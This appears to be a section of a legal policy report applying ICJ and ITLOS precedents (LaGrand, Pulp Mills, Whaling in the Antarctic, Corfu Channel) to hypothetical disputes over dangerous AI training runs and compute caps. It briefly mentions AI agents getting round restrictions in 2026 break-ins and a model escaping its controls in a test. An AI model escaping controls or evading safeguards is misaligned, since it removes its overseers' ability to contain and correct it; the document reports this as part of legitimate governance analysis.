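The ICJ issued its fastest order in the LaGrand case. Arizona was due to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, on 3 March 1999. American officials had not told him of his right to contact his consulate until December 1998, years after his death sentence. Germany filed its case on the evening of 2 March, and the next day, without a hearing, the ICJ unanimously told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution. The State Department passed the order to Arizona's governor without comment. The US solicitor general told the Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

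Germany continued the case, and in June 2001 the judges ruled that such orders are binding. The English text of the court's Statute refers only to measures that "ought to be taken", while the French text is firmer. The court relied on the purpose of the power, reasoning that its judgments would mean little if one side could destroy the subject of the dispute while the case was running. By thirteen votes to two, it found that the United States had broken the order in this case. Governments can no longer argue, as France's defenders could in 1973, that such an order is only a recommendation.

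Argentina was less successful in 2006, when it asked the court to halt construction of the pulp mills and the court refused by fourteen votes to one. Neither mill was due to open for more than a year, so pollution was not imminent, and the judges thought they could deal with the skipped consultations in the final judgment. They added that Uruguay was building at its own risk. Uruguay then asked for an order against Argentine protesters who were blocking bridges over the river. The court refused by the same margin in January 2007, since construction was progressing despite the blockades.

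| Case | Request | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand (Germany v. United States) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | Order to prevent the execution |
| Genocide Convention (Ukraine v. Russia) | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Order to suspend military operations |
| MOX Plant (Ireland v. United Kingdom), ITLOS | 9 November 2001 | 3 December 2001 | 24 | No halt; order to cooperate |
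| Southern Bluefin Tuna (Australia and New Zealand v. Japan), ITLOS | 30 July 1999 | 27 August 1999 | 28 | Catch limits; experimental fishing restricted |
| Land Reclamation (Malaysia v. Singapore), ITLOS | 5 September 2003 | 8 October 2003 | 33 | No halt; joint expert study |
| Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France) | 9 May 1973 | 22 June 1973 | 44 | Order to avoid tests causing fallout |
| Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay) | 4 May 2006 | 13 July 2006 | 70 | Refused |

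An order issued within about a month could arrive before a long training run ended, if the claimant knew the run had started. But the table leaves out the time before filing, and a claimant against Britain or Canada would first have to give six months' notice.

A government that tried to stop a data centre during construction would be told, as Argentina was, that nothing dangerous could happen until the building opened. If it waited for the training run, it might learn of the danger too late. Releasing a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to the LaGrand execution, because a company often announces a date and nobody can reverse the release.

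### What the sea tribunal did with uncertain science

ITLOS has a little more freedom than the ICJ to order urgent measures. It can order them to prevent serious harm to the marine environment as well as to protect the parties' rights, even while the parties are still choosing arbitrators for the main case.

In 1998 Japan began what it called an experimental fishing programme for southern bluefin tuna, a depleted species, on top of the catch it had last agreed with Australia and New Zealand. Japan said the extra fishing would show whether stocks were recovering. ITLOS said it could not settle the scientific argument, but it considered the matter urgent and told the parties to act with "prudence and caution". It held all three countries to their last agreed catches and barred experimental fishing unless the others consented or the fish counted towards the quota. In August 2000, however, the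 arbitrators hearing the case decided by four votes to one that they had no jurisdiction, because of a dispute clause in an older tuna treaty. They cancelled the order, which had restrained Japan for eleven months. A similar order against an AI laboratory might provide a useful delay, but the laboratory could resume as soon as the case failed.

The MOX plant case is closer to the AI problem because the two sides disagreed about how large the risk was. Britain was about to open a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland wanted the tribunal to suspend the authorisation, arguing among other things that bringing in plutonium would be irreversible. Britain called the risk of pollution infinitesimal. ITLOS did not decide who was right. It saw no need to suspend the authorisation in the short time before the arbitrators took over, partly because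 Britain had promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material in the following months. It ordered the two governments to exchange information and work out ways to prevent pollution, and the plant started up later that month.

Malaysia did somewhat better in 2003, when it complained that Singapore's land reclamation was damaging the strait between them. The judges said harm could not be excluded. They let the work continue but required the two countries to appoint independent experts to study its effects within a year, and told Singapore not to proceed in ways that might cause serious harm. The experts' report helped produce a settlement in 2005. An AI claimant could similarly ask the court to have outside experts admitted to the laboratory while work continued. The defendant would find this easier to accept than a halt, though it would worry about exposing its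 secrets.

### Is a small chance of a catastrophe urgent?

Suppose a claimant asks a court to halt an AI programme and can show a two per cent chance that it will kill a very large number of people before the court gives judgment. No international court has ruled on a request like that, and there are good arguments for and against granting it.

The claimant could argue that the test sets no minimum probability. The ICJ asks whether the risk is real and whether the act could occur before the judgment, and a two per cent risk is real by any aviation regulator's standards. In its 2025 climate opinion, the court weighed probability and severity together when it described the duty to prevent harm, so it would be odd to ignore severity when deciding whether that duty needs urgent protection. These orders are also meant to ensure that the final judgment is still worth having, and after a global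 catastrophe there might be no court to give one. The ICJ issued its 1973 order on evidence that merely did not exclude harm. Wrongly refusing to order a pause might also do far more harm than the money and time lost by wrongly ordering one.

The defendant can reply that a possibility is not an imminent risk, and that the 1973 order predates the modern test. In the MOX case, a small chance of grave and lasting harm did not persuade the judges when the other side had promised some restraint. If a big enough disaster made up for any lack of evidence, claimants could stop almost any project, including vaccine laboratories and nuclear power stations, by imagining a worse outcome. The defendant could also argue that delay may do harm by letting a rival with lower standards take the lead.

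Beginning in 2008, a few people asked national courts and the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create black holes that would swallow the Earth. The European Court refused an emergency order. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010, holding that even a complainant who alleges the destruction of the planet must explain coherently how it would happen, and that general distrust of accepted physics is not enough.

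That seems the right standard, and an AI claimant can come closer to meeting it than the collider's opponents could. The physicists who ran the collider agreed that it was safe, whereas many AI researchers, including some who build these systems, think a catastrophe is possible. AI agents also got round restrictions in the 2026 break-ins, though this is not evidence about mass deaths. A claimant would still need to show that a particular programme is dangerous in the next few months, not just that frontier AI is dangerous in general. A request that only warns that AI might end the world someday would probably fail. It would have a much better chance if it named a model, cited a test in which that model escaped its controls, and asked for the model to stay offline until independent experts had examined it.

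## Can judges test a claim that a programme is legitimate research?

Any agreement that restricts dangerous AI work will probably exempt some of it, because researchers may need to train and probe powerful models to learn how to make them safe. A government accused of breaking the agreement could claim that its project is safety research. Japan defended its whaling as research when Australia sued it at the ICJ, and the judges tested the claim and rejected it.

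### Whaling under a research permit

Members of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set catch limits through the International Whaling Commission (IWC). In 1982 the commission voted to cut all commercial limits to zero from 1986. Japan objected, which would have exempted it, but withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia later said Japan withdrew it because the United States was threatening trade sanctions.

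Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit", and they may sell the meat. Japan started an Antarctic research programme called JARPA in the first season after the moratorium took effect for it, under which it killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. JARPA II replaced that programme in November 2005 and had no end date.

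According to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year under its JARPA II programme. Japan said it wanted to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in the boundaries between stocks, and improve the rules for managing minke whales.

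The whalers hit the minke target only once, with 853 in the first season. They averaged about 450 a year and killed 103 in 2012–13. They took 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a fire on its factory ship and sabotage by the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd. The judges accepted that sabotage might explain part of the shortfall, but noted that the catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

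### The arguments

Australia sued on 31 May 2010 in the common interest of the convention's members, relying on its own and Japan's optional clause declarations. Japan objected that Australia's declaration excluded disputes about contested sea areas, and that some of the hunting took place off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. The judges unanimously rejected this objection because the exception covered only areas where two states' claims overlapped, and Japan claimed nothing there. New Zealand joined as an intervener, a state that is not a party to the case but may give its view of what the treaty means.

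Australia argued that JARPA II was commercial whaling under a "guise", though it accepted that some research requires killing whales and did not claim that the programme would harm the stocks. It cited a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government wanted whaling to continue "in some form or another". Japan answered that the IWC had adopted the moratorium because it lacked data on whale stocks, so collecting data was the obvious response.

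The two sides also disagreed about how closely a court could review Japan's decision. Japan first argued that judges could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings it accepted a stricter test, under which the decision had to be "objectively reasonable" and rest on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence.

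### The court's test

The judges split the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in two and asked first whether the programme involved scientific research. One of Australia's experts had proposed four criteria: achievable aims that matter for conservation, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The court declined to adopt them or write its own definition. It accepted that JARPA II involved scientific research because scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data.

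The harder question was whether Japan was killing the whales for the purposes of that research. The judges accepted Japan's stated aims without asking whether they were worthwhile, and considered whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to" achieving them. They did not ask whether Japan had chosen the best method. Because Japan had issued the permits, it had to explain the objective basis for its decision.

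Officials could also want to keep the whaling fleet employed without disqualifying the programme, because governments often have several reasons for a policy. But those other motives could not help justify the programme, because the research aims alone had to account for the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat to pay for the research, but it could not kill more whales to have more meat to sell.

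The judges in the whaling case said they did not need to decide whether the programme had scientific merit, although Peel (2015), introducing the judgment in a legal journal, writes that the court found it "lacked scientific merit". A court that applied the whaling test to an AI safety experiment would therefore not have to say whether the experiment was good science.

The court looked at seven features of the programme:

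| Indicator | What the judges found in JARPA II |
|---|---|
| Choice of lethal methods | Some data did require dead whales, but Japan produced no study of whether other methods could replace part of the killing |
| Scale of the killing | The minke target was about double JARPA's, although the two programmes' aims largely overlapped |
| Sample sizes | Japan gave little explanation for the figure of 850, and by its own calculations the fin and humpback targets were too small |
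| Targets against catch | Catches fell far short for years, but Japan never changed its aims or targets |
| Duration | There was no end date, where a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate |
| Scientific output | Japan pointed to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales, after killing about 3,600 |
| Cooperation | There was little sign of work with other research institutions |

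The sample sizes did the most damage to Japan's case. Its scientists used a standard formula, which Australia accepted, in which the number of whales depends on how small a change they want to detect and how long they take. If 90 per cent of mature female minke whales are pregnant, detecting a yearly fall of 1.5 per cent requires 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Japan used six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, even though it said it was studying competition among all three. For most of the traits it wanted to measure in minke whales, it did not explain why it had picked values that led to a total of about 850. The judges thought this supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had chosen the total first.

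Japan's explanation for its small catches weakened its case. It said the programme could still produce useful results with fewer whales if the research ran longer or accepted less accuracy. The judges reasoned that this made it hard to see why the target had to be 850.

During the hearings, a judge asked what work Japan had done on non-lethal methods before setting its targets. Japan cited a one-page summary from 1997 of a disagreement within the IWC's Scientific Committee and an unpublished 2007 paper about the older programme. The paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

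### How the judges used the experts

Australia called Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist, and Nick Gales, the chief scientist of its Antarctic programme. Japan called Lars Walløe, a Norwegian professor who advised his government on marine mammals. All three submitted written statements, then answered questions from the judges and from lawyers on both sides.

The judges mostly avoided choosing between the experts. When the experts disagreed about whether scientists can reliably tell a whale's age from its ear plugs, the court called this a matter of scientific opinion and did not settle it. It relied instead on points that an expert had conceded or the other side had not answered. Walløe conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly, that the fin whale plan was "not very well conceived", and that the six-year period was "arbitrary". He thought the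 minke target was about right but did not give the court his calculations. Mangel said that Japan could get nearly the same accuracy from fewer whales, and Japan did not refute him. The court heard from none of the Japanese scientists who had designed the programme.

### The ruling and its critics

On 31 March 2014 the court held by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits fell outside Article VIII. Japan had therefore broken three bans: the moratorium, the ban on factory ships and, by taking fin whales, the ban on commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean. The judges held that these bans cover all whaling that fails the research test, apart from aboriginal subsistence hunting, and did not decide whether JARPA II was commercial. Japan had to revoke its permits and issue no more under that programme. The court refused to order Japan never to authorise whaling that was not for research, because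 every member already had that duty, but it said it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering future permits. It sided with Japan on one point, finding by thirteen votes to three that Japan had submitted its plans for scientific review as the rules required.

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) sets out the dissents. Judge Hisashi Owada, who was Japanese, argued that a court must presume good faith and that Australia should have had to prove Japan's programme unreasonable. He traced the words "objectively reasonable" to a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef, in which the appeal body warned panels not to substitute their own scientific judgment for a government's. Judge Ronny Abraham thought the majority had only raised doubts, and he would have ruled against Japan only if its means and aims were manifestly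 mismatched. Judge Mohamed Bennouna argued that a programme not run for profit could not break a ban on commercial whaling.

In his dissenting opinion, Yusuf (2014) called the court's test "extraneous" to the treaty and found it "paradoxical" that a programme could be scientific research but not be for purposes of research. He thought the judges should have asked whether the moratorium and changing attitudes to whaling had narrowed the right to issue permits.

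Yusuf's paradox is weaker than it sounds, since a programme can include real research and still kill more whales than the research needs. Owada had a stronger argument, because the convention lets each government set the number it "thinks fit". But if that were decisive, any member could have escaped the moratorium by issuing itself permits. Judge Kenneth Keith, who voted with the majority, described the test more modestly than some of the dissenters did. He asked whether coherent scientific reasoning made the decision justifiable, and Japan had no studies to show that it did. A fairer complaint is that the judges never said how much weight each indicator carried, so a government planning a new programme could not know in advance whether it would pass.

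Other critics wanted the court to go further. Young, in *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v Japan)*, asks whether the judgment was progressive or a missed opportunity to develop environmental law. The court could have developed the precautionary principle, for example, which both sides and New Zealand had argued about. Judge Antônio Cançado Trindade, who voted with the majority, pointed out that the judgment did not dwell on it.

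### What happened to the whales

Japan said it was disappointed but would comply. It cancelled the next season's hunt and sent ships south in 2014–15 only for research that did not kill whales. But in November 2014 it proposed a new programme to kill up to 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. The plan left out fin and humpback whales, included a review halfway through, and explained its catch numbers at much greater length. An IWC expert panel concluded in 2015 that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales. The fleet sailed anyway that December and killed 333 whales that season and in each of the next three. The annual catch was well below JARPA II's target but well above the 103 whales killed in 2012–13.

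In October 2015 Japan also changed its optional clause declaration to exclude disputes about the research, conservation and use of living resources of the sea. Australia therefore could not ask the ICJ to apply its own test to the new programme. A claim under UNCLOS might still have been possible, but no state brought one.

In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic. In 2023 its whalers caught 294 whales, fewer than half the number its Antarctic and North Pacific research programmes had together planned to take each year. In 2024 Japan added fin whales to the species its whalers may hunt.

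Antarctic whales are thus safe from Japan's fleet, but the judgment is only partly responsible. Demand for whale meat had been falling for decades, the hunt depended on subsidies, and the factory ship was old. The ruling directly saved one season's whales and probably made research whaling harder to defend, but Japan also learned from it how to write a better permit application. Perhaps most worrying, Japan ended its obligations by narrowing its consent to be sued and later leaving the treaty. It then limited itself to a smaller programme at home, but a state that left an AI agreement might not.

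### An AI project that claims to be safety research

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP but, like the whaling convention, lets each government license larger ones "for purposes of safety research". One government licenses a laboratory to train six models a year at 10²⁶ FLOP. The stated aim is to learn whether methods for detecting deception still work on larger models. Another member suspects the laboratory is building its next product, and sues.

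The government would easily pass the court's first question, since testing for deception is plainly research. On the second, the claimant could win by showing that the project was too large for its stated aim. It would not have to prove that the project was commercial or that anyone meant to cheat, just as Australia won without proving that JARPA II was commercial whaling.

The indicator that carries over best is whether the government considered a less dangerous method. The laboratory could have tested its detectors on existing models, or on smaller ones within the cap. The government could reply that some kinds of deception appear only in large models, much as Japan replied that nobody can examine a whale's stomach without killing it. That may well be true, but judges can ask for the analysis behind the claim. If the government has none, it is in the same position as Japan, which had none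 either.

Judges could also examine the programme's scale, though less precisely than in the whaling case. Whale researchers had an agreed formula for sample sizes, but there is no comparable formula for how much computation a safety experiment needs. The claimant could still propose training three models with 10²⁵, 2 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These would show how well the detectors work as models grow, and would together use less than an eighth of the programme's computation. The government would then have to explain why it needed six models at the top size. If every unexplained choice matched the size of the company's next commercial release, the judges might suspect that the government had chosen the total first and designed the research to fit it.

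Judges could compare the plan with what happened if someone had metered the computation. A laboratory that trained two of the six models and announced that it had enough data would have undermined its own licence application. What the laboratory did with the models afterwards would be more revealing. Whale meat is a by-product that is eaten once, but a trained model is the very thing the cap is meant to prevent, and its owner can use it repeatedly. If the company sold access to the models or used them to write its software, this would not prove a breach under the whaling test, because a state may have mixed motives, but it would be a strong reason to examine the programme's scale closely. A better-drafted exemption would require the laboratory to delete the models when the experiment ended.

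The remaining indicators are much less useful. An open-ended programme looked suspicious in the Antarctic whaling case, but researchers may need to keep testing AI for as long as companies keep changing it, so a court could reasonably ask only for milestones and a result that would end the work. Publication counts could mislead, because a responsible laboratory may withhold a paper that would teach people how to get past its detectors, while a cynical one can publish plenty of harmless papers from a project with another purpose. Cooperation is also a poor test, because keeping a dangerous model away from outsiders is good security. The judges could instead ask whether the laboratory had admitted inspectors or another government's evaluators under strict controls.

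### When nobody can read the research plan

The whaling test worked largely because Japan had documented so much of its programme. IWC rules required Japan to submit its research plan to the Scientific Committee, where 63 participants refused to take part in the 2005 review and wrote their own critical commentary. Japan also reported its permits and catches. Most of the inconsistencies that led the court to rule against JARPA II were in Japan's own plan or in what its lawyers and expert said in court.

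If an AI project is secret, the claimant might know only that a data centre was drawing a great deal of power. Under the whaling test the government must explain why its licence was reasonable, so a refusal to explain should count against it. This shift in the burden, which Owada and Abraham objected to, is the most valuable part of the judgment for AI. But the claimant would first have to show that a run above the cap had probably happened, and the government might say that national security prevented it from answering.

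A court that relied on results and track record would also have little evidence while it could still prevent harm. JARPA II was more than eight years old when the judges ruled, and they had seven seasons of catches to compare with the plan, but a dangerous training run may take a few months.

A treaty can avoid much of this by not letting governments license themselves. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, has the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap as MIRI's draft agreement and would leave exemptions, including those for safety evaluations, to an international agency. Two-thirds of the agency's fifteen-member council would have to approve an exemption, and the agency would oversee any run above the cap. Development that broke the limits without authorisation would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.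 A judge would then decide whether the agency had approved the run and whether the laboratory had kept to the terms, which is much easier than deciding whether the research was reasonable.

This design leaves disputes about what counts as research to the council, where governments might trade votes for exemptions. The agency would share information about a declared run with other members only after finding a violation, so a government that thought the agency had been too lenient would have no records of the run to show a court. The draft does let the agency place auditors inside high-risk organisations, and members can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. For judges to apply the whaling test, the treaty would also need to require a written research plan before each exempt run and let them read it in confidence. The plan would set out the aim, the reasons for the scale and the alternatives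 considered.

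## How would dangerous AI development be proved in court?

A state that accuses another of dangerous AI development has to prove its claim, but most of the evidence is inside the other state's laboratories and data centres. AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, and a government would probably guard its own programme even more closely. The ICJ has some experience of cases like this, and its rules help the claimant a little.

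### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

The party that asserts a fact must prove it. The ICJ (2007) restated this rule in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a case about genocide in the Bosnian war. A claimant must therefore prove that a training run took place, and a defendant government that says its officials inspected the laboratory must prove that they did.

The standard of proof depends on the accusation. In its genocide case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), Bosnia argued that it only had to show its claims were more likely true than not, because it was alleging a breach of treaty rather than a crime. Serbia wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had occurred and that Serbia was responsible for it. On the separate charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, they required "a high level of certainty appropriate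 to the seriousness of the allegation". Bosnia won on that charge over the Srebrenica massacre, according to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007).

The International Court of Justice has never explained what standard of proof applies to less serious charges. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in 2003 that parties knew little more than that graver accusations need better evidence. In the Pulp Mills case, Judge Christopher Greenwood thought the balance of probabilities should be enough in environmental disputes, because a higher standard would make them almost impossible to win. The majority did not say whether it agreed.

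A claimant in an AI case would do better to allege a less serious breach, such as that a government let a company exceed a limit or never assessed a risk. Such an allegation would probably attract a fairly ordinary standard of proof. An allegation that the government knowingly risked human survival looks like an exceptionally grave charge, and the judges might want near certainty.

In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that a precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove its mill harmless. The court answered that such an approach might help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. That is frustrating for a country worried about AI, but if an accusation were enough to shift the burden, an innocent state could easily lose. One leaked log can prove that a secret run happened, but a government that wants to prove that none happened has to account for every large group of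 chips on its territory. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

The court makes an exception that could help in AI cases. In 2010 it ruled on Guinea's complaint that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled a businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, without proper procedure. It held that a claimant generally need not prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, because officials who did follow it can normally produce the paperwork. A claimant alleging that nobody assessed the danger of a training programme could therefore expect the government to produce an assessment.

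### When the evidence is on the other side of the border

Britain had no witness who saw anyone lay the mines in the Corfu Channel. The judges accepted that a state often cannot get direct proof of what happens on territory another state controls, so they allowed such a state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, and Albania's control of its waters did not by itself shift the burden of proof.

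The court then sent naval officers from neutral countries to the Albanian coast. They reported that in ordinary weather, lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying, which helped the judges conclude that Albania knew about it.

A claimant in an AI dispute could build a similar case from import records showing that 10,000 chips had entered the country, readings from a power substation, and the later appearance of a model of unknown origin. Each piece of evidence would prove little alone, but together they might be enough if the defendant had no other explanation.

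The Corfu Channel case also dealt with evidence that a state had obtained unlawfully. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect mines as proof. The court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still used what the navy had found. If a government hacked a foreign AI laboratory, a court might likewise use the stolen files as evidence while ruling that the hack was illegal.

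Judges care about where evidence comes from. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ treated material with caution if it was prepared for the case or came from a single source. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it paid particular attention to admissions that hurt the side making them. It gave great weight to facts that the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had found after full trials, but almost none to the tribunal's indictments. It also relied heavily on the UN Secretary-General's report about Srebrenica, because the report was prepared independently and drew on many sources. A finding by international AI inspectors would therefore carry much more weight than a report by the claimant's own government.

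Intelligence material tends to meet these criteria poorly. The United States told the ICJ that Iran had fired the missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* off Kuwait in 1987, and offered satellite images, missile fragments and witness accounts. In 2003 the judges held that this evidence did not prove Iran's responsibility. A state with better material may decide not to use it, because that could expose an informant or a tapped cable.

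### What happens when a state keeps its secrets

Under Article 49 of its Statute, the ICJ can ask either side for documents or explanations, and it takes "formal note" of a refusal. It cannot fine anyone or search a building, and its experts can enter a country only if the government lets them in.

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania argued that Britain, the claimant, had sent warships to intimidate it, and the court asked Britain for the ships' orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The judges said they could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events suggested.

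In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, which it said were military secrets. Bosnia asked for the full text and argued that, if Serbia refused, it should have to prove that it had not been behind the crimes. The ICJ refused both of Bosnia's requests for unedited copies, observing that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the war crimes tribunal. It said it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but never identified any that it had drawn.

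Bosnia's legal representative, Sakib Softic, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) about the refused request. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* also quotes the court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, who dissented and expressed regret. His complaint is hard to answer because the files came from the body that directed Serbia's military policy, and Bosnia lost on whether Serbia had controlled the killers.

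Other courts go further than the ICJ. In 1999, in a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that when a government refuses to supply information, a panel may infer that the information would have hurt the government's case. The ICJ could reason the same way but has been reluctant to. A refusal to explain would probably hurt a government accused of dangerous AI development if the claimant already had strong circumstantial evidence, but it would do little for a claimant with almost no other evidence.

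One compromise is to let independent experts read the secrets and report only their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked this way at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. Judges might accept such a report, but the losing side would have had no chance to challenge the evidence. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a party would most want to challenge evidence of that kind.

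### How well do the judges handle science?

In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina and Uruguay gave the International Court of Justice thousands of pages of conflicting data about the River Uruguay. Several of their scientists addressed the judges as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The majority of the judges advised parties to call such scientists as expert witnesses in future, then assessed the data themselves.

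Judges Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma argued in a joint dissent that this method was flawed because lawyers cannot weigh complicated scientific evidence without help. They said the court should have appointed its own experts or at least had the parties' experts questioned. They also objected to consulting technical advisers privately, since the parties cannot respond to advice they never see. By then the court had appointed experts in only two cases, Corfu Channel and a 1984 boundary dispute in which Canada and the United States had asked for an expert.

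The court's use of experts then improved. In the whaling case, the judges and both sides' lawyers questioned the experts. In 2016 the court appointed two experts in a boundary case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua to examine a stretch of Caribbean coast that the sea keeps reshaping. They visited twice and reported that a channel that once ran behind the beach no longer existed. The court relied on that finding when it awarded most of the beach to Costa Rica in 2018.

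In 2020 the court appointed four experts to advise on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the war there. In its 2022 judgment, the court awarded $60 million for plundered resources, close to one expert's estimate of their value. But it did not accept another expert's estimate that the war had caused several million excess deaths, and settled on a range of 10,000 to 15,000 deaths for which Uganda owed reparation.

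Experts could inspect the coast in person, while the death toll came from a statistical model. Counting chips in a building is more like inspecting the coast, and estimating the chance that an AI system will escape control is more like estimating the death toll, but with much less data.

### Did a training run exceed 10²⁴ FLOP?

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and one party accuses another of a secret run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rates Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume each one averages half that rate, or 4.95 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Reaching the limit would then take about 2.02 billion chip-seconds, or 23,400 chip-days.

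| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 4 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours |

The first row shows why the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. The other rows show how little time a well-equipped violator would need.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the claimant proved that 1,000 chips ran for 23 days, but the defendant showed that they reached only 30 per cent of their rated speed, the total would be about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is legal. The number format matters too. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers behind the 990 figure, and the draft counts whichever total is higher. A run with 8-bit numbers could therefore exceed the limit in about half the time. A claimant should aim to prove several times the limit,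 so that it wins on any reasonable assumptions.

The claimant would have to establish four things:

| What the claimant must prove | Where the evidence would come from | How the defendant might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: the site had enough of them | Import and sales records, inspection, intelligence | Some were idle, or customers abroad were renting them |
| Time: they ran for long enough | Power and cooling data, the operator's logs | The site is always busy |
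| Use: they trained one model | Training logs, saved copies of the model, whistleblowers | They were answering users' questions, or training several small models |
| Purpose: no exemption applied | The licence, the research plan, what the company did with the model | This was approved safety research |

Possession of AI chips is the easiest part to prove because the chips are expensive and few companies make them. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have governments find them through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Inspectors' counts would be the strongest evidence in court, since inspectors work for neither side.

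Power data can help establish when chips were in use, but are much less useful for establishing what they were used for. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts. That load would be obvious at an otherwise empty warehouse but hard to notice at one of the largest AI sites, which draw hundreds of megawatts. Power readings also cannot show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

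Company accounts are too coarse to prove that an illegal run took place, although judges would consider them reliable because companies prepare them for other purposes and face penalties for lying in them. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's stock market filing lists a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and separates research from serving customers. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the whole illegal run would cost about $1.4 million, less than one six-thousandth of that bill.

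Logs of individual jobs would be much better evidence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computation, recording details such as the chip-hours, user and model for each job. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That could be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to check whether a company has shifted its effort away from building stronger models. But if the error were 6 per cent of everything a company ran, one with 100,000 H100s could hide more than ninety runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year.

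An engineer who worked on the training run could supply much of the missing evidence, because the ICJ values direct knowledge and an engineer can explain what the logs mean. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, recommends both audit trails that are hard to falsify and legal protection for such people. The ICJ can hear a witness in private but can't compel one to appear, and a witness who needs asylum first may look as if the claimant has paid them.

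Purpose would matter only if the defendant claimed an exemption, and the defendant would then have to prove that the exemption applied.

### How far off could the estimates be?

Without the logs, a claimant would have to rely on outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The better one counts operations from the model's design and training data. The other uses the hardware and how long it ran, and usually requires more assumptions. A government studying a foreign laboratory from outside will often have information only about the hardware.

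Outsiders can misjudge how much computation went into training a model. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people had generally overestimated the computation behind its Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some took well under that. In a LessWrong discussion that started with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one careful amateur cut an estimate of the training computation for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth to about 25,000.

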